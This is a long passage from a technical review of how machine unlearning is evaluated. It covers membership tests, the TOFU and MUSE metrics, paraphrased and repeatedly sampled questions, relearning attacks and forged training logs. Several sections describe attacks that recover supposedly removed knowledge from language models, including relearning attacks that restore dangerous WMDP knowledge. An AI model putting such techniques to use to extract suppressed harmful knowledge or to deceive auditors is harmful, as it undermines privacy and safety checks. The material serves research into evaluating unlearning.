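Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, used a measure that counts both kinds of error and found a much smaller change. After they retrained models without 5% of the data, the accuracy of a test based on the model's confidence rose by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The two teams used different tests and settings, but a modest average increase seems more likely than a large one.

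### Comparing the model before and after

All the privacy tests so far use only the model that exists after unlearning. Someone who also has the earlier version can learn more by comparing the two. Liu and colleagues recognised this danger and left it for future work. They suggested that operators could use cryptography to control access to old models.

Chen and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2021. The attacker trains shadow models, unlearns some data from them, and records their confidence vectors before and after. A classifier then learns to tell removed samples from samples that were never in the training data. If a model's confidence about a photo drops from 99% to 60%, the drop suggests that someone asked for the photo's removal.

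Fu and colleagues extended the attack to distinguish removed, retained and unseen samples. Hayes and colleagues had briefly tried a three-way test using only the unlearned model. Their test identified retained images easily but often failed to distinguish removed images from unseen ones. Fu and colleagues' attack separates the groups better by using both the original and unlearned models' confidence in the correct label. This confidence tends to start high and fall for removed samples, stays high for retained samples, and is lower throughout for unseen ones.

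Their simplest baseline is closely related to the forgetting rate. It runs an ordinary membership test on both models and concludes that a sample was removed if the result changes from "training data" to "not training data". For ResNet-18 models retrained on CIFAR-100, the baseline had an F1 score of 58% on removed samples, compared with 80% for the new attack. F1 combines the share of removed samples that an attack finds with the share of its guesses of removal that are right. A changed result is evidently a noisy sign of removal, because results also change for samples that nobody removed.

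Across the ResNet-18 experiments, the new attack's overall score ranged from 57% to 96%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The attack usually worked better after exact unlearning than after approximate unlearning, because retraining changes the model's confidence on the removed samples more. Its success is therefore not evidence that unlearning failed. An attacker who kept the old model's outputs can identify the removed samples even after perfect removal.

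Xue and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find people who had stayed. Their attacker is a user who requests a removal and then queries the model before and after, perhaps with the excuse of checking that it worked. The model's confidence barely changes on retained images, because it has memorised them, but it shifts more on images it never trained on. The attack uses this difference as its signal:

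$$\Delta = p_{after} - p_{before}$$

where $p$ is the confidence in the correct label. The researchers fit one normal curve to the rescaled differences for retained images and one for unseen images, and compare the two heights as LiRA does. But each curve covers all images of its kind, so this is a population test and needs far fewer shadow models.

| Data and network | Old model only | New model only | Both models |
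|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The CIFAR-10 results may overstate the danger. When Xue and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 without 5% of the data, its accuracy on unseen images fell from 81% to 67%. This surprisingly large loss would make unseen images easier to spot. On SVHN, accuracy fell by less than one point and access to both models still helped by about 12 points, so the effect doesn't depend on a large loss of accuracy.

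Differential privacy almost eliminated the advantage, reducing the attack's accuracy to between 51% and 53% after retraining. It also lowered the models' accuracy on unseen images by 33 to 43 percentage points. Fu and colleagues had better results with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, it lowered their attack's score from 63% to 44% and the model's test accuracy from 68% to 63%.

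### What a strong test costs

A per-example test takes a lot of compute because it needs many shadow models for every sample. Hayes and colleagues needed more than 10,000 unlearned models to evaluate one method on small images. Their PaLM 2 experiment was feasible only because fine-tuning on 1,300 examples is quick and they used 10 shadow models of each kind instead of 128. As described, it requires about 160 models, although they count 2,400 by multiplying the 20 models that never trained on the extra examples by the 20 that did. Cadet and colleagues ran unlearning on more than 100,000 models in all.

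RULI needs less computation than U-LiRA because it tests many samples with the same shadow models. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 samples takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model with RULI, and about 270 times as much with U-LiRA. RULI is therefore practical for a small image classifier, but they acknowledge that it may be impractical for the largest language models.

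## How is forgetting measured in large language models?

Computing a forgetting rate requires a list of removed samples and a membership test that can detect them. A model retrained without those samples is also needed to show what the score should be. All three are hard to get for large language models.

People who want a large language model to forget something often have facts in mind, and one fact may appear in thousands of documents. The scope of a request can also be unclear. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the film versions. Similarly, if a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Requests like these don't come with a fixed list of samples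 to count.

Even when the list is clear, the other two requirements still have to be met. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Position*, point out that researchers often can't access a language model's training data, and that retraining would be too expensive even if they could.

A language model also produces its output differently, building its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a separate confidence vector for each token. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so a tester can score either the probabilities or the finished text, and the two scores may disagree.

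### Membership tests on pretraining data

Most membership tests for language models start from the model's loss on a text and apply the same rule to every text. A per-example test requires training many shadow models, and training even one large language model is expensive.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that these lower-compute tests often do no better than guessing. Some studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the chance that a test gives a random training text a higher score than a random unseen text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the unseen texts in those studies were newer than the training data, so the tests may have detected only the difference between old and new writing.

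To see whether a stronger test would work, the researchers ran LiRA on models built like GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained more than 4,000 of these models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on text from a large collection of web pages. Each attack used 128 shadow models. In the main experiment, they followed common practice by training on about 20 tokens per weight and going through the data once.

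LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Its AUC was 0.699 on a model with 85 million weights, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at about a billion, with no steady trend as models grew. Repeating texts in training made them easier to recognise. When a model with 44 million weights trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

An AUC of 0.7 corresponds roughly to a test that flags 65% of training texts and 35% of unseen ones. At those rates, full retraining would have an expected forgetting rate of only about 46%, because the share of removed texts that the test flags would fall from 65% to 35%, not to zero. The flags left after retraining would all be false alarms, which an unlearning method shouldn't try to eliminate. Repeating the experiment on a leading model would mean training it more than a hundred times.

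The researchers also found no correlation between how recognisable a text was and how easily someone could extract it. They tested the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently classified as training data, of which 713 really were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even the training text that was easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

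### TOFU and the truth ratio

In benchmarks, researchers fine-tune an existing model on new text and then try to remove part of that text, the forget set. They can then produce the retrained model that is otherwise missing, because repeating only the fine-tuning without the forget set is feasible.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

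The main measure starts from how strongly a model favours a correct answer over incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a reworded correct answer and $A$ a set of five wrong answers in similar wording. The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The researchers reword the correct answer because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording.

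One question is about which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. Suppose the correct answer has 10 tokens and a total probability of 0.001, which is about 0.50 per token, and the wrong answers average 0.10 per token. The truth ratio is then 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, so the model assigns a clearly higher probability per token to the correct answer. A model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might assign about 0.30 to all the answers, for a ratio of 1.

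The tester computes this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one, and compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if both sets came from the same distribution. This probability, the p-value, is the forget quality. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the models, and both over-forgetting and under-forgetting lower the value.

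Forget quality falls very steeply as the largest gap grows. For the 10% forget set, which has 400 questions, the standard large-sample formula gives a forget quality of about 0.70 for a largest gap of 5 percentage points, 0.04 for 10 points, and about two in ten million for 20 points.

Forget quality also depends on the number of questions. The 1% set has only 40, so a gap of 10 points gives a forget quality of about 0.99. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports the same score for its method on this set, where the maximum is 1. A 10-point gap on the 10% set would fail the usual pass mark, which *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives as a p-value above 0.1. A high forget quality on a small forget set may only mean that the test had too few questions to detect a difference.

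TOFU pairs forget quality with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores for knowledge of the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. A single very low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.30 and the ordinary average is 0.72.

The first results are dated, but they show why the benchmark needs to measure both forget quality and utility. In early 2024, none of four simple methods achieved a forget quality above 0.01 when removing two authors from Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. On larger forget sets, some models scored well, but only after losing much of their utility. One unlearned model, when asked what was next for an author, began a sentence about a series and ended by repeating the word "running".

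### MUSE's three measures of forgetting

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures forgetting in three ways, each matching something a data owner might want.

Verbatim memorisation measures whether the model can continue a removed text. The tester gives it the first $l$ tokens of each text $x$ in the forget set $D_f$ and compares its continuation with the real one:

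$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\, x_{[l+1:]}\big)$$

ROUGE-L, the version they use, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The score combines the share of the model's words and the share of the original's words that belong to this sequence. If the real continuation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on a mat", the shared sequence is "the cat on mat". That is four of the six words in each text, so the score is 0.67.

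Knowledge memorisation applies the same kind of comparison to questions $q$ about the removed text and their answers $a$:

$$\text{KnowMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(q,a) \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big)$$

Word overlap is a crude measure of knowledge because it can score a false answer higher than a correct one. One question is which position the politician Stuart McDonald was appointed to, and the answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". By the calculation above, the correct reply "He is the party's new treasurer" scores 0.60, while the false reply "The SNP's new leader" scores 0.75.

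Privacy leakage uses a membership test called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least likely tokens in a text. The tester measures how well it separates the forget set from held-out texts of the same kind, and compares the result with the one for a retrained model:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{unlearned} - \text{AUC}_{retrained}}{\text{AUC}_{retrained}}$$

MUSE defines the AUC so that it is close to 0 when the removed texts are clearly recognisable as training data, and close to 1 when they look even less familiar to the model than held-out texts. For the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.94 would therefore have a leakage of 100%, which indicates over-forgetting, and one with an AUC of 0 would have a leakage of −100%. Lee and colleagues accept any leakage between −5% and 5%.

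The table shows some of their results on the news articles. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the removed text while limiting how much the model differs from the original.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
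| NPO plus training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO plus a penalty for changed outputs on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

NPO with further training on the retain set almost stopped the model from continuing the removed articles word for word, but the model still answered many questions about them. A membership test could also easily identify these articles because they were unnaturally unfamiliar to the model. Raising the loss came closest to the retrained model on privacy, but it ruined the model. The removed and held-out articles were probably hard to tell apart because the model had become equally bad at both.

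Before unlearning, the membership test separated the forget set almost perfectly, far better than LiRA did on pretraining data. Lee and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on a small collection of articles, and repeated exposure makes texts much easier to recognise. Privacy results from such benchmarks may therefore not apply to a page that a model processed once among billions.

### Recognition, reproduction and refusal

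Of these measures, only privacy leakage is like the forgetting rate in measuring whether a test can still identify the removed data as training data. It also includes the retrained model's result, which the forgetting rate leaves out. The table compares it with the others, including two widely used benchmarks that have no retrained model. RWKU covers knowledge about 200 famous people, and WMDP covers dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

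| Measure | What it shows | Role of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, privacy leakage | Whether a test recognises the removed text | Part of the formula |
| MUSE, verbatim memorisation | Whether the model can continue the text | Reported for comparison |
| MUSE, knowledge memorisation | Whether the model can answer questions about it | Reported for comparison |
| TOFU, forget quality | Whether the model favours true answers as much as a retrained one does | Part of the formula |
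| RWKU | Mainly whether varied and hostile prompts still bring out the knowledge | None |
| WMDP | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | None |

Forget quality is closer to exposure, the measure Liu and colleagues used for planted sequences, than to a membership test. Forget quality and exposure both compare the probability a model gives to the true text with the probability it gives to invented alternatives, so they can detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's output.

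A forgetting score can reward the wrong behaviour if it isn't compared with a retrained model's score. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model can bring its ROUGE score close to zero by refusing every question about the forget set, although a retrained model would still make partly correct guesses. On MUSE's news questions, the retrained model scored 33.1. Several later papers use TOFU's data without its comparison to the retrained model, and count any failure to give the original answer as success.

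Yoon and colleagues propose reserving the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified dataset, and calling other methods suppression, editing or refusal. Suppression may be the right goal for someone who wants a model to stop explaining how to make a weapon, but it is much weaker evidence that someone's personal data no longer affects the model.

### Changing the wording of the question

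Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82% relied on separate questions about forgotten and retained material. They then made small changes to the questions.

One experiment combined two TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A retrained model answered correctly about the author to keep and wrote something false about the author to forget. An unlearned model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused the whole request. Another method uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, but the classifier missed the combined question, and the model named both authors correctly.

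For WMDP, they replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text used for unlearning. The change shouldn't matter, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. They also tested a model treated with RMU, WMDP's own baseline method, which distorts the model's internal signals on dangerous topics. Its accuracy fell by 28%, apparently because RMU had made it react to the term.

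Thaker and colleagues also built a filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It searches each TOFU question and answer for a forgotten author's name and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It did this for every question about the forget set in the 1% and 5% settings and for 99.7% of them in the 10% setting, without harming any other answers. TOFU's truth ratio can't be computed for the filter, because every answer that contains the name has a probability of zero.

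Rewording a question can also bring back answers that seemed to be gone. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) adapts RWKU to count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on all nine paraphrases of a question, including when unrelated questions come first. Another language model judges the answers. This stricter rule raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 6% to 28%, depending on the unlearning method. The original model's accuracy also rose by 17%, so part of the increase comes from giving a model more chances.

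*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) traces the problem to training. Methods usually suppress a fact in one form, such as a particular question and answer, and leave other forms largely intact. Scoring can also miss other forms. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows answers that score near zero but still contain the sensitive information in other words, and calls this spurious unlearning.

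*ShadowBench*, a benchmark published in November 2026, includes indirect questions, which don't name the person or thing the model is supposed to forget. After unlearning with NPO, the ROUGE score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on direct questions fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still answered 64.9% of the indirect questions correctly, compared with 100% before. Even that fall probably overstates the forgetting, because accuracy on the benchmark's sanity check, which should have stayed at 100%, dropped to 75.8%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the indirect questions fell further, to 35%, but its accuracy on the sanity check also fell to 36.5%, so the damage was hardly specific to the target.

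### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks take only the model's most likely answer, choosing the top token at every step. Deployed chatbots usually sample, so a less likely token can start an answer that leads to the removed information. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how much this matters. If $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the $j$-th answer reveals the information, then

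$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

which is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. Suppose each answer to a question has a 1% chance of containing a secret. One answer will almost always look safe, but the chance that at least one of 128 answers contains it is about 72%.

The researchers asked versions of a small Llama model questions about 20 forgotten TOFU authors and sampled 200 answers to each question. A second model checked whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows the results for unrestricted sampling. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set.

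| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But even the retrained model, which never trained on these authors, got at least one of its 128 answers right about 62% of the time, presumably because names, genres and parents' jobs aren't hard to guess in that many tries. In a similar test on the news articles, a retrained model correctly gave 669 as the replacement for bus route 666 in one of 64 answers.

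The excess over the retrained model is therefore a better sign of remaining knowledge. For NPO, it grows from about 4 points with one sampled answer to 12 points with 128, so repeated sampling uncovers more of what the model kept. BLUR-NPO is below the retrained model with both one answer and 128, and RULE is far below it. That suits an operator who never wants the information to appear, but it is over-forgetting if the aim is to hide the removal.

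Leakage also depends on how the operator samples answers. A setting called top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens. With a strict limit, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of answers, even when the researchers increased the randomness in other ways.

### Testing the metrics themselves

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 of these metrics on models whose training data is known. The team trained 30 versions of a Llama model with one billion weights on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in various forms, and 30 on similar text without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the AUC with which it separates the two groups.

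The researchers also tested each metric's robustness on unlearned models, starting with about 400 and discarding those that had lost too much utility or that the metric didn't rate as unlearned. A metric loses points if its reading moves back toward "remembered" when the model's weights are rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. It also loses points if brief retraining on the forget set raises the unlearned model's score more than the score of a model that never had the data. If the unlearned model's score rises by 0.4 and the other model's by 0.2, the metric gets 0.5.

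| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership test using loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership test using Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

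Extraction strength, the best-performing metric, measures how little of an answer the model needs before it can complete the rest exactly. If the model needs only the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding ones.

The four membership tests separated the two groups of models well but scored low on robustness, and Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. However, the low robustness scores may reflect a flaw in the unlearning method instead of the tests. Rounding the weights changes the model and may have exposed knowledge that the method had hidden badly, in which case a test could have been correct both before and after rounding. The good faithfulness scores also come from only one small model and facts it had learned through fine-tuning.

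Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of their scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, had the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but a privacy score of only 0.003. The retrained model's forgetting score was 0.31. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, ranked first overall because its forgetting score of 0.32 was close to the retrained model's and its utility was intact. But forgetting more than the retrained model still raises a method's overall score, so a method could in principle beat the retrained model's overall score of 0.58. Other ways of combining the scores gave very different rankings.

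### What researchers report in 2026

No single measure has become standard. TOFU is still the most common starting point, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* calls it the de facto testbed. In October 2026, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* listed TOFU, WMDP and RWKU as the representative benchmarks. Researchers now share OpenUnlearning, which runs TOFU, MUSE and WMDP with the same code. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), for example, takes its model, data splits and metrics from OpenUnlearning, and compares forget quality with the success rate of hostile and multilingual questions.

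Recent papers tend to report several measures. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) combines an extraction score, a language model's grading of answers to paraphrased questions, and tests of general usefulness. It uses RWKU's ROUGE scores, which take little compute, only to guide the choice of settings.

Newer benchmarks address some of the earlier criticisms. According to the September 2026 survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, DUSK tests knowledge that the forget and retain sets share, ORT varies how questions express a fact, and DUAL separates facts learned in pretraining from those learned in fine-tuning. The survey also warns that results are distorted when a benchmark tests whether a model has forgotten information it never learned, and that privacy rankings change with the data, model, unlearning method and attack settings.

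## Can any test of a model's outputs prove that data has been removed?

No. A test of a model's outputs can provide evidence about removal, but it can't prove that the removed data no longer influences the model. To get from "the test no longer recognises this photo" to "the photo's influence is gone", a tester has to make four assumptions:

1. If the outputs still carried a trace of the photo, the test would detect it.
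2. If the weights still carried a trace, it would appear in the outputs.
3. Once the model treats the photo as unseen, the photo has no other effect on it.
4. The outputs come from the model that the operator claims to have changed.

All four can be false.

### Where the inference breaks down

A weak test can miss traces of removed data that a stronger test would detect. In *Learning with Unlearning*, a November 2026 paper, a membership test for one CIFAR-10 class was right only 56.5% of the time before unlearning, so its fall to 51.9% afterwards is weak evidence of forgetting. The paper also reports that, on individual CIFAR-100 images removed with SalUn, the unlearned model's accuracy was close to the retrained model's, differing by about five percentage points. However, U-LiRA, a per-example test, distinguished the two models with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing.

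A negative result can also stop being valid when other people withdraw their data. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) warns that an operator who relies on such a result might wrongly skip a removal, and that an attacker could expose a particular person by choosing which other samples to have removed.

Traces of removed data can remain in a model's weights without appearing in its outputs. A classifier's last layer turns internal signals, called features, into class scores. Editing that layer can stop the model from naming a class even though the features still distinguish that class from others. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that the features of images from removed classes can stay clustered together. Such traces are hard to remove because the weights involved also help the model handle the retained data. *Learning with Unlearning* sorted a network's weights by whether they matter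 to the retained data, the removed data or both, and found that only 0.06% mattered mainly to the removed data.

A sample can also affect a model's outputs on other inputs. Poisoned data, for example, is designed to do this. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned samples. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour those samples had caused. Liu and colleagues tried Forsaken on CIFAR-10 models with 2%, 4% and 10% poisoned data. It raised recall, the share of a class's images that the model identifies, but did not improve accuracy.

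A deleted record can influence a model even through other people's removal requests. Suppose a clinic publishes a model whose predictions depend on whether one patient, Anna, tested positive, and those predictions affect whether younger or older patients withdraw their data. Anna then withdraws too, and the clinic retrains from scratch. Someone who knows how patients tend to react, and can tell from the new model which age group is missing, can infer Anna's result. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) uses a similar construction to show that a deleted record can be exposed even when unlearning imitates retraining perfectly.

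### Relearning tests

A relearning test checks for hidden traces of removed data by briefly training the unlearned model on that data and measuring how quickly the model learns it again. A retrained model gets the same training for comparison. If the unlearned model learns the data much faster, it probably kept some information from its original training. The tester needs a copy of the model or permission to train it, so the test requires more than access to the model's outputs.

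*Learning with Unlearning* uses such a test alongside a membership test and cautions that chance-level membership scores "do not by themselves prove successful unlearning". The table shows why, using averages over three runs with a small image network on CIFAR-10. LwU is the paper's own unlearning method. Relearning consisted of one pass over the removed images and an equal number of retained ones.

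| Removed data | Model | Membership test accuracy | Accuracy on removed data | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | Original | 56.5% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| One class | Retrained | 50.4% | 0% | 0% |
| One class | LwU | 51.9% | 0% | 91.7% |
| 500 random images | Original | 56.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 500 random images | Retrained | 48.2% | 91.3% | 94.4% |
| 500 random images | LwU | 54.9% | 96.9% | 97.2% |

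After LwU removed a whole class, the model never identified that class correctly, and the membership test did little better than guessing. By both measures, the model resembled the retrained one. Yet one pass of training brought its accuracy on the class to 91.7%, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed at zero.

The test is much less informative for the 500 random images. A retrained model already classifies most of them correctly, so there is little to relearn, and the final gap of 2.8 points is about as large as the variation between runs. In another experiment, the model only had to choose between two classes at a time. Relearning brought every version, including the retrained one, to between 76% and 99% accuracy, presumably because two classes are quick to learn.

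*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) scores a removed class's recovery against its recovery in a matched retrained model, and counts only the excess as evidence of a leftover trace. With ResNet-18, Bad-T and DELETE showed the most recovery, more than the retrained model, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ were among the methods with the least.

Results can also reverse from one dataset to another. *UNO* (2025) trained image generators for 50 steps on 20 examples of what they were supposed to have forgotten. Every unlearned model then produced the removed content less often than the retrained model did when the data was handwritten digits, but more often when it was photos of celebrities. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

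### Relearning in language models

Forgotten knowledge also returns quickly in language models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning attack to versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned dangerous knowledge from WMDP. The attack raised accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points in the model unlearned with RMU and by 30 in the one unlearned with its variant Adaptive-RMU. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting and usefulness combined on the smallest TOFU forget set, the best of eight methods. But both it and PDU, a strong competitor, did worse after a single pass over the forget set.

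Training on the forget set could teach the model the same facts again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reduces this problem by fine-tuning on only 10% or 30% of the removed facts and asking the model about the rest. It tested five unlearning methods on a Llama model with three billion weights. Much of the knowledge left out of the fine-tuning data came back.

Fine-tuning a model can bring back forgotten content even when the new text contains none of the removed facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows this with harmless text and attributes much of the effect to syntax rather than subject matter. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark that varies how closely the new text is related to the removed text. Even loosely related text partly reversed unlearning, and the effect was stronger when the two overlapped more. A customer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo an earlier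 removal by accident.

### What fast relearning shows

If an unlearned model relearns data much faster than a matched retrained model, some effect of the original training probably survived. This doesn't mean that anyone can extract the data from the model as it stands. When the model relearns a whole class, the result also doesn't identify which photos had the lasting effect, so it can't show whether one person's photos were forgotten. Without a retrained model for comparison, fast relearning may only mean that the material is easy to learn.

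The size of the recovery can also mislead if models start from different accuracies. If one model rises from 30% to 50% and another from 45% to 55%, the first gains twice as much but still ends up less accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that have nearly the same accuracy on the forget set before relearning.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence because it has several possible causes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that some models recovered little because unlearning had ruined them overall. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, ordinary relearning failed to restore removed image classes even though their features were still clustered. The researchers then designed an attack that exploits the clusters. A model might also relearn more slowly than a retrained model would, as the digit generators did, and this is a sign that someone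 altered it.

### The same weights with or without a photo

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training with a photo and training without it can produce the same weights. If so, even a complete inspection of the weights can't prove that the operator removed the photo. Testing the outputs can't prove it either, because they depend only on the weights and the input.

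They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose one friend wants a brick back, and another friend has lent an identical brick that is still unused. The builder can return the unused brick and leave the castle alone, because the castle would have been exactly the same with either brick.

Neural networks don't even need identical photos for this. At each step, training averages the changes that a batch of $b$ samples calls for:

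$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L(w_t, x_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on sample $x_i$. Suppose a model has a single weight, and two photos have gradients of 3 and 1, which average 2. Two other photos with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5 have the same average, so a training step on either pair changes the weight by the same amount.

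Thudi and colleagues use this to forge a training log, a record of the weights and the batch at every step. An auditor normally checks such a log by recomputing steps and accepting small numerical errors. For each step whose batch contains the photo, the forger tries many batches without it and keeps the one that best reproduces the recorded change in the weights. The forged log lists the new batches but the old weights. An operator could present it as evidence of retraining without having changed the model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a related case, in which a model's owner forges a log to deny ever having trained on someone's data.

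Larger batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the changes that individual samples call for, a batch's average lies at least $\tau$ from the overall mean with a probability of at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}$$

Two batches that are both within $\tau$ of the mean are within $2\tau$ of each other, so either can replace the other at that tolerance. For $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the limit is 10% with batches of 1,000 and 0.1% with batches of 100,000. Thudi and colleagues extend this to whole logs and prove that the chance of successful forging approaches 1 as batches grow. However, the guarantee is weak at ordinary batch sizes. Even if the chance of failure is only 0.1% per step, forging a log of 1,000 steps is guaranteed only about a 37% chance of success.

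In their experiments on a small network for handwritten digits, the forged steps differed from the recorded ones by about $10^{-6}$ with batches of 1,000. When the forger could draw on only 1,000 samples in total, the error was still below $10^{-4}$.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for a procedure, not for the model it produces. An operator can claim to have run a particular algorithm, and an auditor can check that claim. Differential privacy likewise guarantees something about how an algorithm handles data, not about any single result. Bourtoule and colleagues also define unlearning in terms of procedures, by comparing the distributions of models that two procedures produce.

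The argument doesn't show that the photo had no effect on this particular model, which was trained on it. But if many datasets without the photo would have led to the same weights, the weights may reveal little about the photo. Thudi and colleagues suggest that forging may therefore be related to privacy, but they leave the connection to future work.

### Replies to the forging argument

Much of the debate is about how large an error an auditor should accept. Baluta and colleagues argue that the auditor should accept none, because a computer that repeats the same operations in the same order gets the same result. They proved that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) agree that this standard can work if the auditor has the original hardware and software, but consider it unrealistic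 otherwise.

Suliman and colleagues instead measured how large honest errors are. They trained four kinds of network, ranging from about 1,600 weights to about 5.7 million, and recomputed every training step ten times. At the usual numerical precision, a forger who had to replace a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, the forger's error was still at least 100 times the largest honest one.

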